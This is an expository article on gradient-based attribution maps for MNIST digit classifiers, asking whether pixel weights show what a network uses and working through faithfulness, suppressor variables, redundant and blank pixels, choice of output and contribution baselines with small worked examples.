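# Do linear pixel weights show what a digit classifier uses?

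## Handwritten digits, classifiers and local linear approximations

A digit classifier is a program that takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns a label from 0 to 9. Most are now neural networks, which contain far too many numbers for anyone to work out the reasons for an answer by reading them. One common approach is to study the network near a single image, where a linear function behaves almost exactly as the network does. A linear function is easy to inspect because it has one weight per pixel. Researchers display the weights as a picture the same size as the image, called an attribution map, and often interpret it as showing which parts of the image the network used.

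When an ordinary network correctly labels an image of a 3, the map of pixel weights usually looks like speckle, although one would expect it to resemble a 3 or at least pick out the strokes that separate a 3 from an 8. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) printed maps of this kind for MNIST, the standard collection of digit images, and for two collections of photographs, and saw "no coherent patterns". The speckle could mean that either the network or the map is odd.

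They also printed maps for adversarially trained models, meaning models trained on images altered to mislead them, and those maps followed edges and other features that a person would notice. Both sets of maps were made the same way, so the difference must have come from the networks. Even so, a map could correctly show how a network responds to tiny changes and still be a poor guide to what the network relies on. A map that looks like a 3 can also come from a network that has learned nothing general about digits.

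### The MNIST images

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. A classifier receives each image as a list of 784 numbers. These range from 0 for the black background to 255 for full ink, and most people rescale them to between 0 and 1.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected the digits from Census Bureau employees and high school students. The makers of MNIST left only a short description of how they processed them, and Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out the missing steps by trial and error. The original images were 128 by 128 pixels, with each pixel either black or white. The makers shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 box and centred it in the 28 by 28 frame by its centre of gravity. Shrinking produced the greys, because a pixel of the smaller image on the border of a stroke covers some ink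 and some background, and gets a value in between.

The centring matters a good deal for pixel weights because each weight belongs to a fixed position, and a position has a consistent meaning only if the digits sit in roughly the same place. Classifiers are sensitive to shifts that few people would notice. Because of a rounding error, the average MNIST digit sits half a pixel off centre, and Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set.

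MNIST is a very convenient test bed. The blog post *Omniscaling to MNIST* includes code that trains 256 models, with ten passes each through the data, in 15 seconds on one graphics processor. Each image shows a single digit with no scenery. People can read essentially all the digits, according to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), so there is a clear human standard to compare a map against.

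The same simplicity limits what a result on MNIST can show. Hardt and Recht note that many convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image) now get under 0.5% of the test digits wrong, and that researchers widely regard MNIST as too easy. The choice of model still matters. On the 1999 leaderboard that Hardt and Recht reprint, a plain linear classifier had 12% error and the best convolutional network 0.7%, so *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that simple and complex models tend to do similarly well on MNIST. But there is good reason to worry about how much MNIST results show. A commenter on *Omniscaling to MNIST* complains that models trained on MNIST often do nothing interesting inside, and the post itself, though enthusiastic about such experiments, warns that success on MNIST is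 not sufficient evidence that a method works at scale.

Previously unused digits from the same source are slightly harder to classify. Yadav and Bottou recovered 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators had never distributed, and a network with 0.82% error on the standard test set had 1.08% error on those. If an attribution method misleads on MNIST's 784-pixel images, where checking is easy, nobody should trust it unchecked on photographs, and even a method that works on MNIST needs a separate check there.

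### From a linear classifier to a network

The simplest digit classifier gives each class c a score by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up:

S_c(x) = w_c1·x_1 + w_c2·x_2 + … + w_c784·x_784 + b_c

Here x is the image, x_1 to x_784 are its pixel values, and b_c is a constant called the bias. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Ten classes need 7,840 weights and ten biases, and training adjusts them until the right class tends to score highest. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 computed one such sum over a 20 by 20 image and sorted images into two classes by the sum's sign.

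A linear classifier applies the same weights to every image, so the weights alone don't show how it scored a particular one. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained a linear classifier on MNIST with all biases fixed at zero, so its ten weight maps describe it completely. For individual images, she multiplied each weight by the pixel's value to get that pixel's contribution to the score. With no biases, the 784 contributions add up exactly to the score. Nearly all the inked pixels in a sample 3 contributed positively to the score for 3, while most of the ink in a sample 6 lowered the score for 1.

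Even for a linear classifier, where nothing is hidden, a weight map can look strange for ordinary reasons. The corner pixels of MNIST are black in every image, so their weights never affect a score during training, and plain gradient training leaves them at their random starting values. A map can also look strange because the classifier combines many weak clues, unlike a person who points at the top bar of a 7. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s and found that it put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the answer.

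A neural network puts further steps between pixels and scores. In a ReLU network (the name stands for rectified linear unit) each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The outputs feed the next layer of units, and the last layer computes the ten class scores. A toy version with two pixels and two units is enough to show what changes:

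h_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_2)

h_2 = max(0, x_2 − 0.5)

S = 2·h_1 + h_2

At the image (0.9, 0.2) only h_1 is on, and nearby the score is 2·x_1 − 2·x_2, so the pixel weights are 2 and −2. At the image (0.3, 0.8) only h_2 is on, and the score is x_2 − 0.5, so the weights are 0 and 1. Brightening the second pixel therefore lowers the score at the first image and raises it at the other. A network has a weight map for each image rather than a single map for all images, though images that switch on the same units share one.

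The class scores, also called logits, can be any numbers. To turn them into probabilities, classifiers apply the softmax function:

P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_0) + exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_9))

Suppose the score for 3 is 9, the score for 8 is 6, and the rest are far lower. The probability of a 3 is then about 95%. Adding 1 to the score for 3 raises that probability to about 98%, and so does subtracting 1 from the score for 8. The probability therefore depends on both evidence for a 3 and evidence against the other digits. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used class scores instead of probabilities to generate images representing a class. Probabilities also change very little near 100%, so their slopes shrink towards zero when the network is most certain.

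The weights for a class score describe only that score. Brightening a pixel might raise the score for 3 but raise the score for 8 by more. Tsipras and colleagues' speckled maps plotted the slope of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, rather than the slope of a score or probability. For the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the right class's probability), that slope is the average of all ten classes' weights, with each class counted in proportion to its probability, minus the weights of the right class.

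### The local linear approximation

The gradient of a class score at an image x is the list of its slopes, one for each pixel. Write f for the score, w for its gradient at x, and d for a small change to the image, also a list of 784 numbers. Then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + w·d

where w·d means multiplying each pixel's change by its weight and adding up the products. This is the local linear approximation. It matches the network's score and slope at x exactly, and makes no promise about images far away.

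Each entry of w describes how the score responds to a small change in one pixel while the other 783 stay fixed. If pixel 400 has weight 2, brightening it by one grey level (1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale) raises the score by about 2/255, or 0.008. Black pixels have weights too, and some of them should be large, because ink in the gaps on the left of a 3 would start to close it into an 8. A correct weight map for a 3 may therefore mark pixels outside its strokes.

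In the toy network, the formula is exact for a small change in brightness but not for a larger one. The score at (0.9, 0.2) is 1.4. Brightening the second pixel by 0.1 lowers the score to 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, as the formula predicts. For an increase of 0.6, the formula predicts 0.2, but the true score is 0.5 because h_2 switches on partway through the change.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using gradients to explain single decisions, and handwritten digits were one of their examples. They trained a classifier on 100 images of 2s and 8s from a US Postal Service collection and mapped the gradient of the class probability. For some of the 2s, the map showed the missing strokes that would make the digit an 8. The maps looked far better than speckle, but they were less distinct on test digits than on training digits. The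 gradient also came from a smooth approximation, because the classifier itself gave only labels, and the approximation disagreed with the classifier on 2% of the test digits.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep convolutional networks and photographs, and wrote it as the first-order formula above. They kept only the size of each weight, not its sign. They observed that a small change to a pixel with a large weight moves the score a lot, and said that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object. The formula implies the first claim but not the second, which they had to test. In a 2013 contest to locate objects in photographs, their maps, with some further image processing, gave 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without object locations. But the contest measured how well the results matched boxes that people had drawn, not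 how well the maps matched what the network used.

### Faithful and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A plausible digit map marks what a person would regard as the evidence, while a faithful one correctly shows how the classifier depends on its input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, sets a demanding standard for faithfulness, under which the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A gradient may not meet this standard even if all its slopes are correct.

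A contribution map can easily look plausible without being faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) shuffled the labels of the MNIST training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new digits was no better than chance, yet a contribution map for a test image of a 0 still clearly showed the digit's shape. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect with a 3.

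This happens because a contribution is a weight times a pixel value. The background of an MNIST image is zero, so background pixels contribute zero whatever their weights, and only the ink can show up. When Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, the signs of the contributions changed, so the map carried some information about the network. But a viewer sees the outline first, and the outline came from the image. The plain weights, without the multiplication, changed substantially, so they did better on this test.

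Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in deciding whether a map is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the map. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a critic can always find a counterexample. The test should be whether the map is faithful enough for a given model and set of inputs.

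Training a network to produce sensible-looking maps may not make it rely on sensible evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this with small images of clothing pasted onto photographs, adding misleading cues such as a coloured square in the corner that usually appeared with a particular class. Some of the training methods directly rewarded gradient maps that fell on the garment. Those methods raised a measure of agreement with the garment's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but average accuracy when the cues no longer matched the classes improved by at most 1.6 points. The better-looking maps were also not reliably more faithful.

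## What it means for a classifier to use a pixel

Checking whether an attribution map marks the pixels a classifier uses first requires a definition of "uses". The same pixel can be essential under one reasonable definition and irrelevant under another.

### Seven definitions of irrelevance

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sets out the main candidate definitions of what it means to use a feature. Each one states when a feature is irrelevant, much as a statistician starts from a null hypothesis, and all other features count as relevant. For a pixel in a digit image, the definitions are as follows.

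| Kind of irrelevance | The pixel is irrelevant if | Digit example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, global | changing it never changes the score, on any possible image | A program crops the border before the network receives the image, so border pixels cannot affect the score |
| Functional, local | changing it makes no difference on any image close enough to this one | The pixel feeds only units that are off for this 3, and small changes leave them off |
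| Functional, at a point | the slope of the score for that pixel is zero at this exact image | The score for 3 peaks at the pixel's present grey level and falls on either side |
| Statistical, marginal | its value alone carries no information about the digit | The task is to tell 3s from 8s, and the pixel has the same mix of grey levels in both |
| Statistical, conditional | it adds nothing about the digit once the other 783 pixels are known | The pixel lies inside a thick stroke, and its neighbours already fix its value |
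| Risk-based | the best classifier of a given type does equally well without it | Linear classifiers trained with and without the pixel reach the same error |
| Causal | setting it by hand does not change the digit | Someone whitens one pixel in the file of a 3, and the writer still wrote a 3 |

A pixel weight is a slope, so it measures functional relevance at a point. (When Raskutti and colleagues classify methods, they list maps of pixel weights under "local" relevance, but the condition they write down is the zero slope.)

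The functional definitions involve only the classifier, while the statistical ones involve only the images and their labels, so a pixel can carry plenty of information about the digit even if a particular network ignores it. Risk-based relevance concerns the best classifier of some type, which may not be the one being tested, and whether a pixel is relevant can depend on the type. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' examples, the label is the square of one feature, and a second feature equals that square. A linear model needs the second feature, but a more flexible model could do without it.

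The causal definition doesn't help much with digits. The writer's choice of digit causes the ink, so editing the ink afterwards cannot change what the writer wrote, and every pixel is irrelevant under this definition. We could apply the definition to the classifier's output instead of the true digit, but that would mean editing the image and seeing how the score changes, which is the same as functional relevance.

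### What a zero weight shows

A pixel's weight is the slope of the score with respect to that pixel at a given image. If changing the pixel doesn't affect the score on any nearby image, the weight is zero. A non-zero weight therefore proves that the score depends on the pixel, at least near that image.

A zero weight does not prove that a classifier ignores a pixel. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) give a simple example with one input, x, and a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−x²)). At x = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the slope, which is the weight of x at that point, is zero. But the probability is about 0.56 at x = −0.5 and 0.73 at x = 1, so moving x away from 0 in either direction changes the output.

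Flat points like this are rare for the class scores of a ReLU network, because the scores are exactly linear in a small neighbourhood of almost every image. Near such an image, a weight of exactly zero means that small changes to the pixel have no effect on the score, but larger changes still can. In the toy network of the previous section, the first pixel has zero weight at the image (0.3, 0.8) because the only unit it feeds is off. Brightening that pixel from 0.3 to 1 switches the unit on and raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7.

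Weights can also be tiny because the classifier is already certain. Raskutti and colleagues got nearly empty maps for confidently classified 0s, although the network had used the image to classify them.

### Suppressor pixels

A pixel can also have a large weight without carrying any evidence about the digit. Suppose that two pixels have the values

a = s + n

b = n

where s is +1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8, and n is noise that has nothing to do with the digit. (The numbers are schematic, since real pixel values are not negative.) For a 3 with n = −1.5, pixel a is −0.5, and anyone going by a alone would guess 8. Subtracting b gives −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, which is right. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly whatever the noise, yet b alone is useless for telling the digits apart because it has the same distribution for both. Statisticians call b a suppressor variable.

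Pixel b is relevant under some definitions in the table and irrelevant under others. It is marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant, because b determines the digit once a is known. It is relevant in the risk-based sense for linear classifiers, provided the noise is large enough to cause mistakes. It is functionally relevant on every image, with a weight of −1. It is causally irrelevant, like every other pixel.

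Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a brain recording in which one sensor picks up a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. In another example, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other channel has 0.04, effectively none. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They worried that a surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

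In photographs, n could be lighting or an object in front of the subject. MNIST images have a clean black background, so n is more likely to come from differences in handwriting. For example, a pixel that gets ink mainly when the pen is thick might help a classifier correct for pen thickness in other pixels, even if thick pens are equally common for every digit.

#### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which is a recipe for extracting a signal from the inputs, from a pattern, which shows where the signal appears in them. A linear classifier's weights are a filter. To get the pattern, they compute how each input varies together with the classifier's output:

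pattern_j = Cov(x_j, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

In the two-pixel example, the output is s. Its covariance with a is 1 and its covariance with b is 0, so the pattern is (1, 0), while the weights are (1, −1). The weights can substitute for the pattern only if the inputs are uncorrelated, and pixels in an image are correlated.

Patterns solve the suppressor problem, but they lose a good deal of information about the classifier. Haufe and colleagues note that for a linear classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern reduces to the covariance of each input with the label. With 3s and 8s, that is the average 3 minus the average 8, times a constant. This map would look very plausible, but anyone could compute it without training a classifier.

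#### How far the problem extends

Haufe's group has since pursued suppressors well beyond brain data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a 2021 benchmark, defined a feature as important if it has a statistical association with the target, and found that many popular attribution methods did poorly when suppressors were present. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived the effect exactly for two inputs with correlated noise. The best linear classifier weights them in the ratio

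1 : −c·s_1/s_2

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s_1 and s_2 are the noise's standard deviations. With the variances that they plotted, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 is enough to give the useless input slightly more weight than the informative one. If the two inputs share little noise, the suppressor's weight is small, so the seriousness of the problem depends on the data.

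Wilming and colleagues also analysed two common tests of an input's importance, removing it and shuffling its values between examples. A suppressor counts as important under both tests, because the classifier performs worse without it. Deleting pixels therefore does not reveal which ones are suppressors.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list eleven popular methods, including the gradient, that can give importance to suppressors. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which says that any feature a method marks as important must be associated with the target. They argue that a method without this property cannot reliably serve its intended purposes, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or discovering something new about the data.

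This requirement seems too strict as a general account of what a classifier uses. Raskutti and colleagues mention the case of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two features is on. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the other, neither alone has any association with the label, but together they determine it. A classifier has to use both, and neither is there to cancel noise, yet the statistical association property would forbid a map from marking either one. (Another example in the same paper, meant to separate marginal from conditional relevance, does not work. Its label is a copy of one feature, so the other feature can add nothing once that one is known.)

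#### Two readings of the same weight

Whether −1 is a good answer for pixel b depends on what the tester wants to know. Potyka and colleagues want scores that describe the function. They prove that any method whose signs correctly show which way small input changes move the output must agree in sign with the gradient, and they recommend gradients wherever the inputs are continuous and the classifier is differentiable. By their standard, −1 is the right weight for b, because the classifier's score falls at exactly that rate when b alone gets brighter. The same number would mislead someone looking for evidence about the digit, since a dark b is no sign of a 3.

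The weight correctly describes the classifier, but it doesn't show that b is a clue to the digit. A classifier that puts weight on a pixel that has nothing to do with the digit also isn't necessarily defective, because the best possible classifier may do the same.

Even "the classifier depends on b" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the noise is the brightness of the scan. If someone turns the brightness up so that both pixels rise by 0.5, the score a − b stays the same. If someone edits the file and raises b alone by 0.5, the score drops by 0.5. The classifier cancels out the scanner's brightness only because it responds to b. Haufe and colleagues use an example of this kind to question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning. It can, if the tester says which change they have in mind. A pixel weight gives only the effect of editing that pixel alone.

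The weights alone also can't show that b is a suppressor, so the tester needs the images too. In another collection of images, b might be independent of the noise in a and tend to be dark in 3s. A classifier with weights (1, −1) would then be combining two real pieces of evidence.

### Redundant neighbours

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same stroke or the same patch of background, so each can largely be predicted from those around it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi measured this redundancy in MNIST in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023). They used principal component analysis, which finds a set of fixed pictures and reproduces each image as a mixture of them. 86 pictures captured 90% of the variance in the 784 pixels, and 153 captured 95%.

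Suppose two pixels are equal in every image and the ideal score is their shared value. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) all give the same score on every image, even though maps of these weights would look very different. No amount of data would give a reason to prefer one set over another.

With the weights (0.5, 0.5), the classifier depends on both pixels, but each is conditionally irrelevant because the other carries the same information. Removing either one doesn't reduce accuracy after retraining, while removing both leaves nothing to predict from. Raskutti and colleagues compared methods on simulated data with nearly identical pairs of features. A method that retrains without one feature at a time assigned almost no importance to any feature. Methods that examine the function assigned importance to both features in each pair, and lasso, a linear regression with a penalty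 that pushes weights to zero, kept only one. Each result is defensible under some definition of relevance, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods is broken.

When two pixels always have the same value, how a linear classifier divides weight between them depends on details of training that have nothing to do with digits. Plain gradient training updates both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Suppose the weights start at 0.9 and −0.7 and must sum to 1 after training. These starting values are far larger than real ones, to make the effect easy to see. Training adds 0.4 to each weight and stops at 1.3 and −0.3, so two pixels that carry the same evidence end up with weights of opposite sign.

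Neighbouring pixels in real images are not identical, so training does change the difference between their weights, but only through images in which the pixels differ. This could account for some of the speckle in maps of ordinary networks. A penalty on squared weights pulls the two weights towards each other. The sum of the two weights is the same in all four solutions above, so the total weight over a small patch of similar pixels should be steadier than any single pixel's weight.

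### Pixels that are always blank

*Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels (8.3%) are zero in all 70,000 MNIST images, so at least 65 are blank in every training image. Other pixels have ink in only a few images. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) notes that MNIST has far more pixels that never or rarely change than FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format.

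A network's first-layer weights for always-blank pixels keep their random starting values, just as a linear classifier's do. The training update for the weight from a pixel to a unit is the pixel's value times the unit's error signal, so the update is always zero if the pixel is coded as zero in every image. To get a blank pixel's weight in the map, we multiply its random starting weight to each active unit by the weight the later layers give that unit, then add the results. Different images activate different units, so the speckle in the corners changes from image to image even though the first-layer weights for those pixels stay the same.

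Melamed and colleagues proved that these leftovers have a minimum size in a simplified setting: a ReLU network with one hidden layer that separates two classes, with training applied only to the first layer. Take the weights for the directions in which the data never vary, square them, add them up and take the square root. With high probability, the result is at least

√(k·ℓ / (2·m·d))

where k of the m hidden units are on, and ℓ of the d input dimensions are unused. With 65 blank pixels out of 784 and half the units on, this comes to about 0.14, with a probability of at least 98%. That is a modest number, and it gives no comparison with the weights of pixels that do get ink. But more training does not reduce it. Smaller starting weights do, and so does a penalty on squared weights.

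The argument depends on coding blank pixels as zero. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) instead follows the common practice of subtracting the average pixel value, 0.1307, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.3081. A blank pixel then has the value −0.42, so training does change its weights. But all 65 pixels have this value in every image, so their weights into a given unit all get the same update and together act as an extra bias. The differences between these weights stay at their random initial values unless a penalty shrinks them.

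Blank pixels are irrelevant under both statistical definitions and the risk-based one, since a pixel that never varies can't help tell digits apart. They are still functionally relevant, because painting a corner of the image white usually changes the score. A blank pixel with a leftover weight can look just like a suppressor on a map, but removing the blank pixels and retraining would not hurt the classifier's performance, whereas removing a suppressor would.

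## Computing a weight for each pixel

A pixel weight is a slope that measures how fast some number computed from the classifier's output changes as that pixel gets brighter. The obvious choice for that number is a class score, but a probability or the difference between two class scores would also work. We could find the slopes by brightening the 784 pixels one at a time and rerunning the classifier after each change. Neural network software gets all 784 at once by backpropagation, which starts at the output and multiplies slopes layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The map can then show either the weights themselves or each weight times its pixel's value. Each of these choices can change the map even though the classifier stays the same.

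### A three-pixel example

A classifier with three pixels is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its score for 3 is

S_3 = 4·min(1, a + b) − 3c

where 0 means blank and 1 means full ink. Pixels a and b lie on the stroke of a 3, and c lies in a gap that should stay blank. Ink on the stroke raises the score until a + b reaches 1, and further ink adds nothing. This flattening is called saturation. One ReLU unit is enough to produce it:

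h = max(0, 1 − a − b)

S_3 = 4 − 4h − 3c

Backpropagation computes the weight of a by multiplying two slopes. The slope of the score with respect to h is −4, and the slope of h with respect to a is −1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So the weight of a is 4 while the stroke is faint and 0 once it is dark enough to switch the unit off.

| Image (a, b, c) | Score | Weights | Contributions | Leftover constant |
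|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stroke (1, 1, 0) | 4 | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Faint stroke (0.3, 0.3, 0) | 2.4 | (4, 4, −3) | (1.2, 1.2, 0) | 0 |

The leftover constant is the part of the score that the contributions don't account for. The full stroke is the clearer 3 and gets the higher score, but its weight map marks only the gap and its contribution map is empty.

The zeros are correct as slopes. Erasing *a* alone from the full stroke leaves the score at 4, because *b* is enough by itself, but erasing both drops it to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a two-input network like this to argue that gradients can miss important inputs, and pointed out that changing one input at a time misses them too.

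### Choosing the output

The score for 3 cannot explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8. Suppose the same classifier scores an 8 by

S_8 = 4·min(1, a + b) + 3c − 2

At the faint stroke, the weights for 8 are (4, 4, 3), so the stroke pixels look like strong evidence for a 3 on one map and equally strong evidence for an 8 on the other. The difference between the scores is

S_3 − S_8 = 2 − 6c

and its weights are (0, 0, −6) at every image. Only the gap separates the two digits, and the classifier switches to 8 once c rises above 1/3. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the same kind of difference using automatically extracted concepts instead of pixels.

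#### A function shared by all the scores

A second reason to prefer the difference comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020). In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, they point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class score changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of g but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Softmax turns the addition into a factor exp(g) in both the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels.

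In the three-pixel example, we can add 5c to both scores. The weight of c for a 3 goes from −3 to 2, so on the map, ink in the gap now appears to favour a 3. The difference between the scores is still 2 − 6c, so the classifier gives the same answer and probabilities on every image. Since g could be any function, we could make the map for a single class score show any picture. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that gradients of single class scores are "meaningless on their own" and advise practitioners to avoid them.

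Ordinary training does little to remove such a function, even though nobody adds one on purpose. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the slope of the usual loss with respect to each class score. This slope is the class's predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. The ten slopes add up to zero, so plain gradient training never changes the sum of the ten classes' weights in the last layer. The average of the ten class scores therefore comes from applying random weights, left over from the start of training, to the last hidden layer.

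These leftovers may be small in practice. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) tested a network that identifies bird species, subtracting the average map of all the other classes from the map for one class. The result looked almost the same as the original map, so the classes can't have had much in common on average. However, these maps came from an inner layer of the network rather than from pixels, and a digit classifier has only ten classes to average over. Subtracting one class's score from another's takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to rely on the shared part being small.

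#### Probabilities

Probabilities ignore any function that all the scores share, and with only two classes they give the same map as the difference. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, show that the probability of the first class is then

P_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_1 − S_2)))

so it depends on nothing but the difference. (They also state that the gradient of the right class's score equals minus the sum of the other scores' gradients. That is true of probabilities but not of class scores.)

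With ten classes, the gradient of the probability of a 3 is

P_3·(1 − P_3)·(gradient of S_3 − weighted average of the other nine gradients)

where each of the other classes counts in proportion to its probability. If 8 is the only serious rival, this is close to the difference between 3 and 8. If 5 and 8 are equally likely, the map contrasts the 3 with both.

Eriksson and colleagues tested this contrast on photographs. For bird images with two plausible species, the single-score maps for the two species were very similar, while the contrast maps were almost complementary. In tests on nine networks, they also changed each pixel by at most 0.003, following different gradient maps. Following the gradient of a class score raised that score, but to raise the class's probability and the accuracy, they had to follow the weighted contrast or the difference from the runner-up. This result is nearly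 guaranteed by calculus, but it confirms that the choice of output matters in practice.

The factor P_3·(1 − P_3) shrinks the weights when the classifier is confident. It is about 0.048 when P_3 is 95% and 0.0001 when P_3 is 99.99%. Because the factor is the same for every pixel in an image, rescaling a single map restores the picture unless rounding errors have obscured it. But the strengths of maps from different images are no longer comparable, and an average over several images will mostly reflect the ones where the classifier was unsure.

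Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general, but class scores for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. They suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option, although its gradient still contains the factor 1 − P_3. The log-odds, log(P_3/(1 − P_3)), would be better for the general question "why 3?" because its gradient is exactly the contrast in brackets above, with no factor that shrinks it. The difference between the scores for 3 and 8 is simpler for the question "why 3 and not 8?"

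The best output to explain may also depend on the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds up gradients along a path of images, so it doesn't rely on the slope at the final image, where the classifier is confident. Its results on a pixel-changing test were worse for class scores than for probabilities in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.13 on average.

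### Weights or contributions

Unlike a weight, a contribution is meant to say how much of the output comes from a pixel's present value, which requires something to compare that value with. In general,

contribution = weight × (pixel value − baseline value)

Shrikumar and colleagues note that multiplying the weight by the pixel value alone amounts to using a baseline of zero. They consider zero sensible for MNIST because it is the background value, and suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Because the baseline is zero, the gap in the three-pixel example never contributes anything, even though its weight is −3 in both images.

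The leftover constant is the score that the local linear approximation predicts for the baseline image. A blank image scores 0. The approximation at the faint stroke predicts this correctly, but the approximation at the full stroke predicts 4. A large leftover constant can therefore be a sign that the approximation fails somewhere between the baseline and the image.

We can also compute the leftover from the network's biases. Grabska-Barwińska gives the formula for ReLU networks: the leftover is the sum of each bias times the slope of the score with respect to that bias. The three-pixel network has a bias of 4 at the output and 1 in the hidden unit. At the faint stroke, the unit is on and the leftover is 4·1 + 1·(−4) = 0. At the full stroke, the unit is off, so the leftover is the output's bias, 4.

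In large networks the leftover can be most of the score. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, measured it for six photograph classifiers on 100 images. Its average share of the class score ranged from 78.5% in AlexNet, the oldest of the six, to 95.0% in DenseNet-161. The weights did not form a template resembling the object, though the researchers had been tempted to guess that they would.

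The leftover is probably less of a problem for contribution maps than it sounds. VGG-19 had an average leftover of 85.5%, yet Grabska-Barwińska found that setting all its biases to zero reduced its accuracy by no more than 1%. This may be because much of the leftover is common to many classes and cancels when the classifier compares their scores. She also removed the biases from another network, ResNet-50, and retrained it so that its contributions added up exactly to the score. The signed maps became more accurate but the best unsigned maps didn't improve, and she concluded that a map can be useful even if its contributions don't add up exactly.

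### Changing how the pixels are coded

Contributions depend on which grey level has the value zero, and that is a matter of convention. Suppose we recode the three-pixel images so that ink is 0 and paper is 1, and adjust the classifier to give every image the same score as before:

S_3 = 4·min(1, 2 − a − b) − 3 + 3c

| Image | Coding | Weights | Contributions | Leftover constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
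| Full stroke | ink is 1 | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Full stroke | ink is 0 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | 1 |
| Faint stroke | ink is 1 | (4, 4, −3) | (1.2, 1.2, 0) | 0 |
| Faint stroke | ink is 0 | (−4, −4, 3) | (−2.8, −2.8, 3) | 5 |

The weights only change sign, as they should, because raising a pixel's value now removes ink. But the contributions change completely. The gap's contribution goes from 0 to 3, and the faint stroke goes from supporting the digit 3 to counting against it.

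Both sets of contributions are correct, but they use different baselines. The original coding compares the image with a blank page, so the faint stroke is evidence for a 3. The new coding compares it with a page covered in ink, so the faint stroke is evidence against a 3 and the blank gap is good evidence for one. If we set the baseline in the new coding to blank paper, (1, 1, 1), we get the original contributions back.

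Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the problem on MNIST. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on images coded from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the images ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network to match. The second network had the same weights as the first, with the biases of the first layer adjusted to cancel the shift:

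new bias = old bias + sum of the unit's input weights

Every unit therefore received the same total as before, and both networks had 98.3% accuracy. Their gradient maps were identical, but their contribution maps differed.

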